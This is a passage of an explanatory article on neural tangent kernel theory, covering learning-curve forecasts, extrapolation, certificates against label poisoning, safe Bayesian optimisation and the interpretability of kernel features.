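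These forecasts still require labels. The researchers used 80,000 labelled images and up to 30,000 polynomials to find the target's coefficients. Because real images are not exactly Gaussian, the polynomials overlap slightly, and simple estimates count some of the target's power twice. To correct this, the researchers subtracted from each polynomial its overlap with the earlier ones. Someone with that many labelled images could instead train a model on some of them and test it on the rest. But the decomposition also shows which polynomials the model learns first, and one measurement of the target can be reused for many kernels and settings.

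### Where the ansatz fails

Karkada and colleagues also looked for conditions that break the ansatz, and one they found is a narrow kernel. On synthetic Gaussian data, the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions stopped matching the true ones when the width of a Gaussian kernel fell to about 1 or below, because the higher-degree features were then no longer small compared with the lower-degree ones.

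Another is a low effective dimension, which they define as (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², where the γᵢ are the variances. Ten equal variances give a value of 10, but one large variance and nine tiny ones give a value close to 1. With a Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak where its two inputs are equal, an effective dimension of about 20 was usually enough. The NTK of networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) was especially sensitive to this condition. For the Laplace and ReLU kernels, the researchers rescaled every image to the same length and evened out the variances somewhat before training. The Gaussian kernel is smooth and worked with effective dimensions below 10.

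The data must also be "Gaussian enough", which the researchers cannot define precisely. The ansatz worked worse on MNIST, a set of simple handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and worse still on a table of mushroom characteristics. For the mushrooms, the predicted trend was still roughly visible, but the numbers were wrong. Complicated photographs are easier to forecast than a small table because their principal coordinates mix many pixels and have distributions closer to bell curves.

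The predicted number of training examples can depend heavily on how the data's variance is spread across directions. If a kernel model has d input dimensions with equal variances, learning a pattern of degree m takes on the order of dᵐ examples. Rizzi and colleagues studied Gaussian data whose variances fall as 1/jᵅ, where j ranks the directions from largest variance to smallest. For α between 0 and 1, and a target sufficiently aligned with the main directions, the number drops to the order of d^(m(1−α)). With 1,000 dimensions, a quadratic target and α = 0.5, it falls from about a million examples to about a thousand, ignoring constant factors. They describe how data geometry affects learning as a largely open question.

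### The same order in networks that learn features

Karkada and colleagues then trained networks with two hidden layers in the feature-learning regime, where the ansatz has no theoretical backing. They gave each network a single Hermite polynomial of Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images as its target, and measured how long training took to reduce the error to 0.1. The networks learned polynomials with larger predicted eigenvalues faster, in the order that the ansatz gives for kernel regression.

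The training time grew as 1/√λ, where λ is the predicted eigenvalue, rather than as 1/λ, the rate expected in the kernel regime. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about ten times as long to learn, while a fixed-kernel model would need 100 times as long. This suggests that some predictions from kernel theory, at least the ranking of polynomials by training time, carry over to networks whose features change. However, each network learned only one polynomial, and the experiment measured training time, not the number of distinct examples. It doesn't provide an error forecast for a feature-learning network on real labels.

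### Far from the training data

The equations so far assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Far outside that distribution, how the output behaves depends on the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the output returns to zero. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a ReLU network in the kernel regime instead becomes a straight line.

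The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss. As we move away from the origin in any fixed direction, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the difference between the slope and that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. This happens because each ReLU unit switches on or off where its input crosses zero, which can happen at most once on a straight path away from the origin. Far out, few units are left to switch, so almost all contribute either nothing or a straight line.

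Suppose a network learns y = x² from inputs between −1 and 1, and continues beyond x = 1 along the tangent at that point. At x = 10 it outputs 19, but the right answer is 100. Xu and colleagues found this kind of failure with quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. Across networks of different depths, widths and learning rates, a straight line explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs outside the training range. Those networks were finite, so the result doesn't seem to require the infinite-width limit.

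Anyone can predict, without running the model, that it will extrapolate in straight lines, but the slope of each line depends on the training data and has to be calculated. Even for a linear target, the slope may be wrong. Xu and colleagues proved that the network recovers a linear target everywhere, given enough examples, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In two dimensions, the four examples (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are enough. When they held one input constant during training, or allowed only positive values for some inputs, the errors outside the training range were much larger. They connect this to misleading correlations, where some combinations of features are missing from the training data, as when a photo collection shows camels only in deserts.

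### When the test distribution shifts

Less extreme shifts are common, as when a model is trained on one mix of images and tested on another. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) extended the average-error formula to such shifts in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*. Their formula adds a table of overlaps between eigenfunctions, in which each entry is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test distribution. On the training distribution, the entries are 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so errors in different patterns simply add up. After a shift, the errors can reinforce or cancel one another.

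A shift can therefore lower the error as well as raise it. Canatar and colleagues showed this with 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. They used the formula to search for weightings of the test images that would minimize or maximize the error, then ran kernel regression and networks 2,000 units wide. The measured errors matched the predicted curves for both the helpful and harmful weightings.

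The formula is simple for linear regression. Suppose the right answer is 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, but x₂ is always zero in the training data. Ridge regression then gives x₂ a weight of zero, however much of this data it is trained on. If both inputs have a variance of 1 at test time, the error can't fall below 0.6² = 0.36. The error is proportional to the variance of the test inputs, so doubling their standard deviation quadruples this minimum to 1.44.

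An engineer can use this to decide which data to collect. For a fixed test distribution and a budget of 30 training images, Canatar and colleagues searched for the best distribution to train on. The distribution they found gave more weight to images near the centre of their class and beat uniform sampling, though a distribution tuned for a small budget could do worse with a larger budget.

Calculating any of these numbers requires the exact test distribution, which Canatar and colleagues acknowledge may not be available when the model is trained. They also list as limitations the computation needed to decompose the kernel, their use of a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, and the restriction to networks in the kernel regime. The result is an average over a stated distribution, which is weaker than a worst-case bound.

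### Could this explain what transformers can learn?

In an online discussion of deep learning theory, one participant asked whether anyone had used NTKs to explain why large language models can do one real-world task and not another, having seen no such explanation. A commenter replied that there probably was none, and that much the same was true of other theories, but that the NTK offered a clear route to one. The commenter suggested a spectral analysis of the NTKs of transformers, the networks behind these models. The eigenvalues would show which functions a transformer learns from few examples and which it hardly learns at all. A supporter of studying the NTK in the same discussion saw it as a baseline without feature learning, not as a final theory.

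Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024) did part of such an analysis in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*. They studied a single infinitely wide transformer block that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding ones. Their kernel is the average product of the outputs of random untrained networks, not the NTK, but they expect similar results for the NTK.

This kernel doesn't change if we shuffle all the tokens except the last in the same way in both inputs. If the data have the same symmetry, eigenfunctions that turn into one another under shuffling must have equal eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to about 1, so each member of a group of m such eigenfunctions has an eigenvalue of at most about 1/m. A function that only counts tokens can belong to a group of one. The simplest functions that depend on position belong to groups of L − 1, where L is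 the number of tokens we can shuffle. Their eigenvalues are at most about 1/(L − 1), or 1/999 with 1,000 such tokens, and the number of examples needed to learn them grows at least in proportion to L − 1.

Lavie and colleagues tested a simplified block with linear attention on short sequences of two symbols, and correctly predicted its outputs on both the training distribution and a shifted one. They also found an approximate shuffling symmetry in the main components of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. These results show that the proposed kind of analysis is feasible. A bound for one block can show that order-dependent functions need more data, but it doesn't explain why a trained language model succeeds at one real task and fails at another, which is the question that prompted the proposal.

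### Which inputs go wrong

An accurate forecast of a model's average error is not enough to identify which inputs the model will get wrong. Suppose 1,000 test images are labeled 1 or −1 and the average squared error is 0.04. If every output is off by 0.2, the model classifies all the images correctly. If instead ten outputs are off by 2 and the rest are exact, the model could misclassify those ten.

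For a single input x, the equations give the prediction averaged over possible training sets, ΣLᵢvᵢφᵢ(x), which differs from the right answer by Σ(1 − Lᵢ)vᵢφᵢ(x). But to calculate this difference we need all the target's coefficients vᵢ, and with those we could calculate the right answer directly.

The variance of the prediction over training sets is easier to obtain. Simon and colleagues' results give it as (E/n)ΣLᵢ²φᵢ(x)², where E is the average test error. Calculating it requires no label for x, so an engineer could use it to find inputs whose outputs depend heavily on which examples were in the training set. It doesn't show whether the model trained on the actual set is wrong about those inputs, and a prediction that barely varies can still be wrong.

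In the equations, a model's error is the sum of the patterns it has not learned, plus the effects of noise and of the particular training sample. For an image, those patterns may be thousands of polynomials in mixtures of pixels, and the equations don't show whether a person could interpret them. The commenter who proposed the spectral analysis also suggested looking at the examples that a finite network classifies correctly and its NTK does not, because these may depend on learned features. Learning curves can show the size of the gap between the two models, but finding those examples requires running both models and comparing their outputs one by one.

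## What can be guaranteed about its behaviour in the worst case?

A forecast of average error can't rule out a bad result on a particular input, or one caused by an attacker tampering with the training data. That requires a certificate, which is a proof that a model's output cannot change under any disturbance within a stated limit. One such certificate gives the number of training labels an attacker would have to change to reverse a decision, and for models trained with squared loss it is easy to compute from the label weights. Another kind of guarantee limits how far the model's output can be from the true value. Engineers use it when they tune machines that a bad setting could break.

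### Counting the labels an attacker must flip

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change a model's behaviour. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who showed they could have poisoned several widely used web-scale datasets for 60 dollars. A label-flipping attack changes some of the labels but not the inputs.

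A fixed-kernel model can be trained with squared loss on labels of 1 and −1, with the sign of its output as its decision. Each label's contribution to the output is then the label times its label weight. Flipping one label changes its contribution from c to −c and leaves the others unchanged, so the output changes by −2c.

Suppose seven labels contribute 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, −0.10 and −0.20. The output is their sum, 0.70, so the decision is positive. An attacker who can flip only one label does the most damage by flipping the one that contributes 0.30, which lowers the output by 0.60 to 0.10. The decision is still positive, so it is certified safe against any single flip. Flipping the label that contributes 0.25 as well lowers the output to −0.40 and reverses the decision.

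To find the fewest flips that can change the decision, we sort the contributions that support it from largest to smallest and add them up until the total exceeds half the output. Half the output here is 0.35. The first contribution is too small, but the first two add up to 0.55, so the attacker needs two flips. This count is the exact minimum, not just a lower limit, because no k contributions can add up to more than the k largest. Sorting n contributions takes roughly n log n steps, while trying every possible set of flips would take 2ⁿ.

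The number of label flips needed to reverse a decision depends on how evenly the labels contribute to the output. If 10,000 labels contribute equally and 6,000 of them support the decision, an attacker needs 1,001 flips. If one label contributes more than half the output, a single flip is enough. Halving every contribution doesn't change the number of flips needed, because the output halves too. A larger ridge that shrinks the contributions therefore makes a decision safer only if it also evens them out.

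The certificate is still useful when an engineer only has the labels as they are after an attack. If flipping up to 50 of these labels can't change the decision, and the attacker flipped at most 50, then the proof also covers the original labels, so a model trained on them would have made the same decision. The engineer has to assume a limit on the number of flips, because the formula can't supply one.

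### From 20 labels to 50,000

In the kernel regime, researchers can calculate how a change in the training data affects a trained neural network. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to derive a poisoning certificate from a neural network's own workings, using its NTK (*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*). They studied graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another. Their attacker changes the training inputs but not the labels, and in a backdoor attack also changes the test input.

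Changing an input alters its similarity to every other input, so there are no fixed label weights to sort. Gosch and colleagues instead calculated the highest and lowest value that each kernel entry could take. They then searched for the worst output within those ranges using a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Some combinations of values within the ranges could not result from any real attack, so the certificate can understate a model's robustness. When the researchers compared the certificate with simulated attacks, the gap was small for slight changes to the inputs and wider for larger ones.

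Sabanayagam and colleagues then derived an exact certificate for label flips. In the infinite-width limit, their networks, which use hinge loss, are equivalent to a support vector machine with the NTK as its kernel. The machine's coefficients depend on the labels, so sorting the original contributions doesn't work. Instead, they wrote the conditions that the retrained coefficients must satisfy into a mixed-integer program, this time without approximation. Solving the program is NP-hard, and the time required can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

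Their experiments were therefore small. One used a two-class version of Cora-ML, a set of papers linked by citations, with ten labelled papers per class. With one of the 20 labels flipped, the most robust architecture classified 79.1 per cent of the unlabelled papers correctly with a certificate, compared with 22.7 per cent for an ordinary network that ignored the citations. With four labels flipped, the researchers could not certify any prediction from a graph network.

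These figures allow the attacker to choose different flips for each test paper, but a real attacker usually has to poison the data once for all of them. Sabanayagam and colleagues also considered the case where the same flips are used against 50 test papers at once, and found that over 40 per cent of the predictions of the graph networks they compared survived four flips. Both calculations used the same model and number of flips, so a certificate means little unless we know which attack it assumes.

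*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit of this exact method at a few hundred training points. It gives two ways to avoid the exponential computation. The first uses squared loss, so that sorting works as in the example of seven labels. The second keeps hinge loss but makes the coefficients independent of the labels.

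In a support vector machine, a number C sets the maximum size of each coefficient. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that if C is small enough, every coefficient equals C whatever the labels are. C is small enough if it is at most 1 divided by the largest row total of absolute values in the kernel matrix. For two training points with a similarity of 0.5, each row adds up to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so any C up to 2/3 works. The decision is then the sign of the sum of the training labels, each multiplied by its training point's similarity to the new input, and we can again sort the contributions.

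A model with such a small C does not correct for overlap, so an example that appears twice in the training data counts twice. This could make the model less accurate, but the researchers found that its accuracy remained competitive on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes.

With more than two classes, the model computes a score for each class and picks the highest, so the attacker has to raise a rival class's score above the winner's. If a label has a positive weight, changing it from the winning class to the rival narrows the gap by twice that weight, because one score falls and the other rises. Changing labels in order of how much each can narrow the gap, largest first, gives the fewest flips needed for that rival to win. Repeating this for each rival and taking the smallest count gives an exact certificate.

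### Voting among models

An older defence, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote among the models. One flipped label can then affect only one vote. Their certificate uses only the models' votes, so it has to assume that one flip can change a vote. If 11 models vote 8 to 3, an attacker has to change three votes, and the certificate covers only two flips. But if we can prove that each vote takes at least 20 flips to change, the attacker needs at least 60, and the certificate covers 59.

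Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flips it takes to change each model's vote, then find the set of votes that would change the result with the fewest flips in total. They tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with infinitely wide networks as the voting models. The table gives the median number of certified flips for kernel regression, which is the number that half of the correctly classified test images can withstand.

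| Dataset | Ridge | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 219 flips (10 parts) | 173 flips (1,000 parts) |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 356 flips (12 parts) | 82 flips (1,200 parts) |

On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into 10 parts instead of 1,000 raised the median by up to 26.5 per cent. This is evidence against the belief that strong guarantees require very many parts. With many small parts, a single flip often can change a vote, and the new certificate then gives the same number as the old one.

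The advantage of fewer parts depends on the ridge. When the researchers lowered the ridge from 100 to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. With a ridge this small, a few flips could change a model's vote even when its part of the data was large. Splitting the data into many parts is therefore unnecessary for strongly regularised models, but it can help less regularised ones.

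A single model trained on all the data did better still. On CIFAR-10, the support vector machine with a small C certified some predictions at up to 1,000 flips, while Levine and Feizi's evaluation had certified none beyond 500. It also certified more predictions than a method that tracks the range of values each parameter could take during training. Kernel regression on all of CIFAR-10 needed too much computation because it requires the similarities between all pairs of training images, so the researchers tried it on a smaller task, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. On that task, the single model's certified accuracy was still close to 80 per cent at a number of flips where the best voting ensemble's had fallen to zero.

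The median of 219 flips is about 0.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels. Before training, the researchers passed the images through SimCLR, a network that had learned its features from images without labels. The certified network had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so its kernel is essentially the inner product of SimCLR features. The proof covers attacks on the labels used to train this network, but not attacks on the images or on SimCLR. It is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

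### Bounding the error

A label certificate compares a model with the same model trained on other labels. An engineer tuning a robot needs a comparison with the truth. Each setting x of the robot's controller has a true performance f(x), and the engineer wants to find a good setting without trying one that damages the robot. A kernel model can predict the performance of untried settings, with a guarantee of the form

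|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x).

Here μ(x) is the prediction of kernel ridge regression. It is also the mean prediction of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty σ(x) with each prediction. The uncertainty is large when x is unlike the settings tried so far, and multiplying it by β gives a limit on the error.

The earlier example with two training points shows where the two factors come from. The new input had the features (0.8, 0.231, 0.554), and the third feature was zero for both training points. If the labels contain no noise, they determine the true function's weights on the first two features but reveal nothing about the third. The model gives the third feature a weight of zero, so its error is the true third weight times 0.554. The formula for the uncertainty gives the same number:

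σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹k(X, x) = 1 − 0.693 = 0.307,

so σ(x) = 0.554. Like the label weights, σ(x) doesn't depend on the labels.

To limit the error, we need a limit on the unknown third weight. We usually get one by assuming a limit on the function's norm, which is the length of its vector of weights. If the norm is at most 3, the third weight is at most 3 in size and the error is at most 1.66. For labels (1, −1), the model predicted 0.4, so under this assumption the true value lies between −1.26 and 2.06.

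The data can't determine this limit. The fitted weights (1, −1.732, 0) have length 2, so the norm is at least 2, but a function with a third weight of 10 or 1,000 would fit both training points just as well.

With noisy measurements, β also has to allow for the noise. A version of the formula in Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, for a ridge δ below 1, is

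β = B + (R/√δ)·√(ln det(I + K/δ) + 2 ln(1/p)),

where B is an upper limit on the norm, R describes the size of the noise, and p is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The determinant, det, is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues. In the two-point example with B = 3, R = 0.1 and both δ and p equal to 0.01, the noise term is 4.26 and β is 7.26. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the error limit then holds for all inputs at once, and continues to hold as more measurements come in. This requires the true function to be a linear rule over the kernel's features, and B and R to be large enough.

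### SafeOpt and the unknown norm

SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015) uses this kind of guarantee to decide which setting to try next. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, in which a model of past measurements guides each new one. SafeOpt starts from settings known to be safe and calculates the lowest performance they could have, μ(x) − β·σ(x). It also assumes a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly performance can change between settings.

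Suppose performance must not fall below 3, and SafeOpt has calculated that one setting achieves at least 5. If L, the most that performance can change per unit of distance, is 4, then every setting within 0.5 units is also safe. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region, SafeOpt tries the one whose performance is most uncertain. Engineers and researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants for controller tuning, robot learning and deep brain stimulation.

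Fiedler and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, every implementation had replaced the calculated β with a rule-of-thumb value such as 2, 3 or 4, so the proof of safety no longer applies. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a randomly generated function with β = 2, and 2,862 of the runs tried at least one unsafe setting. They also tested β = 2 on 100 random functions, with 10,000 datasets for each. The true function left its supposed limits somewhere in about 27 per cent of datasets on average, although the rate varied widely between functions.

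Calculating β properly restores the proof only if the engineer knows a valid limit B on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers rarely do. An engineer may know the greatest force a motor can produce, but the norm is the length of a possibly infinite list of weights, and the researchers know of no reliable way to derive a limit on it from ordinary engineering knowledge. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) call the assumption "a severe limitation" in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that the search becomes overly cautious if B is too high. If B is too low, the search may try unsafe settings.

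In the 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues propose a remedy called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. Its safety relies only on a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on the measurement noise. If a setting has a measured performance of 5.2 and the noise is never more than 0.2, its true performance is at least 5. With L = 4 and a threshold of 3, all settings within 0.5 units of it are again safe. The kernel model is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a bad value of β can waste experiments but can't make them unsafe.

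A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret than a norm, and an engineer may be able to get one from physics or a detailed simulation. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating it from measurements on the machine, because those measurements would already have to be safe. In their tests on artificial functions, LoSBO was safe and outperformed existing methods on several types of function. But LoSBO's safety proof does not use the kernel model, so its success is not evidence that kernel error limits are reliable in practice.

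*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the kernel guarantee and estimates the norm from data. The algorithm generates random functions that agree with the measurements so far, and sets B to one of the largest of their norms. According to the paper's theorem, 38 random functions are enough to give 90 per cent confidence that B has at least a 90 per cent chance of exceeding the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and on a real inverted pendulum (a rod that a motor must keep balanced upright), and reported better results than with SafeOpt.

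The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. In the two-point example, this means assuming that the unknown third weight is typical of the third weights the algorithm generates, which the two measurements can't confirm. Tokmak and colleagues replace an assumed limit with an assumption about how typical the true function is. This may be easier to accept, but it still needs justification from outside the data.

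### A certified answer can be wrong

We computed the certificate for the seven labels without knowing the right answer. If the right answer was −1, the certificate proves that the model would make the same mistake after any single flip. A model that always answers 1, whatever its training data, gives the same answers after any number of flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore distinguish the share of predictions that are certified from the share that are both certified and correct. Calculating the second share requires the right answers for the test inputs.

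The guarantees used in SafeOpt are about the true function, but they depend on assumptions about it. Even when these assumptions hold, a small error at one setting doesn't show which features the model used to make that prediction.

Suppose every 3 in a set of training images was written on yellow paper and every other digit on white paper. A model that responds to the colour of the paper would classify an 8 on yellow paper as a 3. The certificate for this wrong answer could cover hundreds of label flips, because hundreds of labels support the same mistake. To discover the mistake, someone would have to test the model on other combinations of digit and paper colour, or find out what its features respond to.

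## Can a person read the features it uses?

We can write the same kernel model with many different lists of features, so looking for a feature that measures colour and reading its weight can mislead us about whether the digit model responds to the colour of the paper. This can happen even if there are only two features and both have names.

### One model, many lists of features

Suppose a model has a feature s, which measures how much an image is shaped like a 3, and a feature c, which measures how yellow the paper is. Training gives s a weight of 2 and c a weight of 0. The output is then 2s, so colour has no effect on it.

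We now replace s and c with the mixtures (s + c)/√2 and (c − s)/√2, which rotates the feature space by 45 degrees. Ridge regression gives the mixtures weights of 1.41 and −1.41. The output is (s + c) − (c − s) = 2s, as before, so an image with s = 3 and c = 1 scores 6 in both versions. But a person reading the new list would see colour in both features, each with a large weight, and could easily conclude that colour matters.

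The same thing happens with any number of features. Rotation preserves inner products, so it leaves the kernel unchanged, and ridge predictions depend on the features only through the kernel. The ridge penalty is the same for both lists, because the squared weights add up to 4 in each. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights would be smaller for the original list, where they add up to 2 instead of 2.83, but a model trained with that penalty doesn't follow the kernel formula.

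A single feature or weight therefore has no meaning unless we have a reason from outside the kernel to prefer one list of features over another. In Burrell's spam filter each feature is a word, and people have good reason to prefer words to mixtures of words. We have no such reason with random features. For each random direction ω, the digit model records cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), but cos(ω·x − b) and sin(ω·x − b) would give the same kernel for any number b, because the change only rotates the pair.

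### Why training forms no new detectors

The neurons of a network are less arbitrary than this. Each neuron passes its value through a nonlinear function, so rotating the values beforehand would change what the network computes. In ordinary trained networks, some neurons also come to respond to recognisable things such as curves or cats. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that this can't happen in the infinite-width kernel regime. (GP stands for Gaussian process, which describes a related limit.)

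Suppose a network's last hidden layer has 10,000 neurons, each connected to the output with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Training can raise the output by 1 by moving each neuron's value just 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With a million neurons and weights of 0.001, each value moves by only 0.001. As the number of neurons goes to infinity, the change in each neuron shrinks to zero, even though the output still changes. In that limit, a neuron that detects cars after training must already have detected them when its weights were random, which is extremely unlikely according to the post.

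One commenter doubted that a car detector was so unlikely to exist among the random neurons. Experiments had found that removing neurons from a large random network can leave a smaller one that performs as well as a trained network. The poster replied that the number of ways to remove neurons grows exponentially with the size of the network. A hundred neurons allow 2¹⁰⁰ choices, so searching among them is itself a kind of training, and the kernel regime includes no such search. Even if a car detector exists, the poster expected such detectors to be so rare that they would hardly affect what the model learns.

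Another commenter objected that features might be combinations of neurons. Interpretability researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the combinations that vary most across a dataset, and PCA might pick out the ones that training had changed. The poster at first denied that combinations would help, then conceded that a combination does change noticeably if it weights each neuron by its effect on the output. In the network of 10,000 neurons, a combination with random coefficients of 0.01 and −0.01 changes by about 0.01, while the combination that uses the output weights changes by 1. But that combination is the output itself, so it doesn't give us an intermediate concept that would explain the output.

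The two also disagreed about transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns another more easily. The poster first wrote that the kernel regime allows none, then weakened the claim to say that it allows the least possible. Training on the first task leaves the kernel unchanged and only changes the function from which training on the second starts. If both tasks involve eyes, the earlier training helps only if eyes affect the output in the same way in both, and it could even do harm. The commenter accepted the proof about individual neurons but wanted experiments. The one relevant study they had found turned out to compute the kernel from a network already trained in the ordinary way, so it couldn't resolve the disagreement.

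In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, keeping the first layer of one network at its random starting weights. Both networks fitted the training images equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer errors on new images. When the researchers plotted how heavily the first layer weighted each pixel, the fully trained network showed a pattern in the shape of glasses, while the plot for the other network had not changed from the start. The later layers of the partly frozen network could still learn features, so it isn't an exact match for a network in the kernel regime, but its first layer shows what a person would find in every hidden layer of such a network.

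### Patterns that survive rotation

We could instead try to read the kernel's eigenfunctions. We calculate them from the kernel and the data, so they don't depend on which list of features we chose. They also split each prediction into separate contributions.

In the earlier example, the two training points had a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and the new input had similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to them. The kernel matrix has two patterns. The training points agree in the first, (1, 1), which has eigenvalue 1.5, and differ in the second, (1, −1), which has eigenvalue 0.5. With labels 1 and 0 and no ridge, the model predicts 0.667. The first pattern contributes 0.467 and the second contributes 0.2, and rotating the features changes neither contribution.

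This solves the rotation problem only when the eigenvalues differ. If the two training points had a similarity of 0, both eigenvalues would be 1, and any two perpendicular patterns would serve equally well. Patterns with equal eigenvalues can still be rotated among themselves.

A pattern can be well defined without being readable. For example, a Hermite polynomial in mixtures of pixels may not match anything a person would name.

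Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, computed the NTKs of several simple architectures on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes, and split the predictions into these contributions as above. For a given photograph, they plotted how strongly each pixel affected each contribution. The leading patterns looked much alike across seven kernels. The fourth seemed to represent the dominant colour of the image, and the fifth to capture horizontal edges.

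The patterns became harder to read further down the list. Tsilivis and Kempe tested each one as a classifier, first on ordinary held-out images and then on images altered slightly to cause errors. Many of the first 100 patterns predicted the right class on ordinary images but failed on altered ones, and these patterns "seem random to human observers". They also tried building models from only the patterns that withstood the alterations, but generally could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness. The model therefore needs more than the patterns people can recognise.

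The fragile patterns also leave the model open to attack. Tsilivis and Kempe used only the kernel and the training data to calculate barely visible changes to images that eventually reduced the accuracy of wide networks to zero. These changes worked about as well as attacks that used the networks' weights. A person can therefore calculate where such a model will fail without being able to say what the patterns that cause the failure represent.

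The researchers chose the names "dominant colour" and "horizontal edges" from their own impressions and didn't test whether other people would choose the same ones. But the pictures show that some of the patterns with the largest eigenvalues in a fixed kernel can be recognisable.

### Reading the kernel of a trained network

The empirical NTK of a finite network changes during training, so its eigenfunctions may reflect features the network has learned. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tested this on networks whose features were already known.

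The first network learned addition modulo 29, which works like a clock with 29 hours, so that 20 + 15 = 6. It had one hidden layer of 512 neurons, and Lin trained it on 70 per cent of the 841 possible pairs of numbers. Its accuracy soon reached 100 per cent on the training pairs but stayed at 0 on the others. Between the 75th and the 100th pass through the data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

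Earlier work had shown how a network of this kind solves the task. Its hidden layer computes waves in each input, such as cos(2πka/29), and its output layer uses waves in the sum, such as cos(2πk(a + b)/29). Each of the 14 frequencies k has a cosine and a sine, which gives 28 wave patterns for a, 28 for b and 28 for the sum. The calculation also produces 28 patterns for the difference a − b, but these cancel out in the answer.

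Lin sorted the eigenvalues of the trained network's kernel from largest to smallest and found sharp drops after the 56th and the 112th. These drops mark off two blocks of 56 eigendirections, each the right size to hold two sets of waves. Lin then measured how much of each set lay within each block, on a scale where 28 means the whole set lies within the block.

| Eigendirections | Waves in a | Waves in the sum | Random patterns |
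|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 56 | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| 57 to 112 | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

So the block with the largest eigenvalues contains almost exactly the waves in the inputs a and b, and the other block contains the waves in their sum and difference. The random patterns score about as expected by chance, since 56 of the 841 directions should capture about 28 × 56/841 ≈ 1.86 of any 28 random patterns.

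Unlike the other block, the input waves were already in the kernel before training. The first layer's part of the kernel is zero for two pairs of numbers unless they have the same a or the same b, so (3, 5) resembles (3, 9) but not (4, 9). At the random start, it also treats all 29 values nearly alike, so shifting every value of a by one place hardly changes the kernel. The natural patterns of a kernel with this symmetry are waves. The input waves come from Lin's encoding of the numbers and the network's architecture, and a fixed-kernel model with this starting kernel would have them too.

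The network needs the waves in the sum for the answer, but they barely overlapped with the second block at the start of training. The overlap grew smoothly during training, fastest around the onset of grokking. These patterns are evidence of feature learning, so they don't show that a fixed kernel would be just as readable. Lin states that none of the paper's networks is in the kernel regime.

Lin's overlap scores compare whole blocks, and even in the trained network, individual eigendirections do not match individual waves. In *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, a post about an earlier version of the work, Lin explains that the eigenvectors match the waves only after a rotation within each block. Lin knew which waves to look for and used the symmetries of the task to find that rotation. Someone who didn't know the algorithm would see that 56 directions belong together,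 but would still have to work out how to split them into meaningful patterns.

Features that emerge in training can be partly predictable. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks that start with very small weights, whereas the kernel regime comes from large starting weights. For modular addition, its theory predicts that the network learns the waves one after another, in order of coefficient size.

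### From addition to language

Lin's next network was a one-layer transformer trained on the same sums. Such networks use only a few frequencies, which vary between training runs, and this one used two. Two frequencies give four wave patterns, so the highest possible overlap was 4. Lin computed a separate kernel for the parameters of each layer. In the attention layer, the top five directions had an overlap of 3.86 with the input waves, and in the final layer, the top five had an overlap of 3.97 with the sum waves. Random patterns scored between 0.10 and 0.16.

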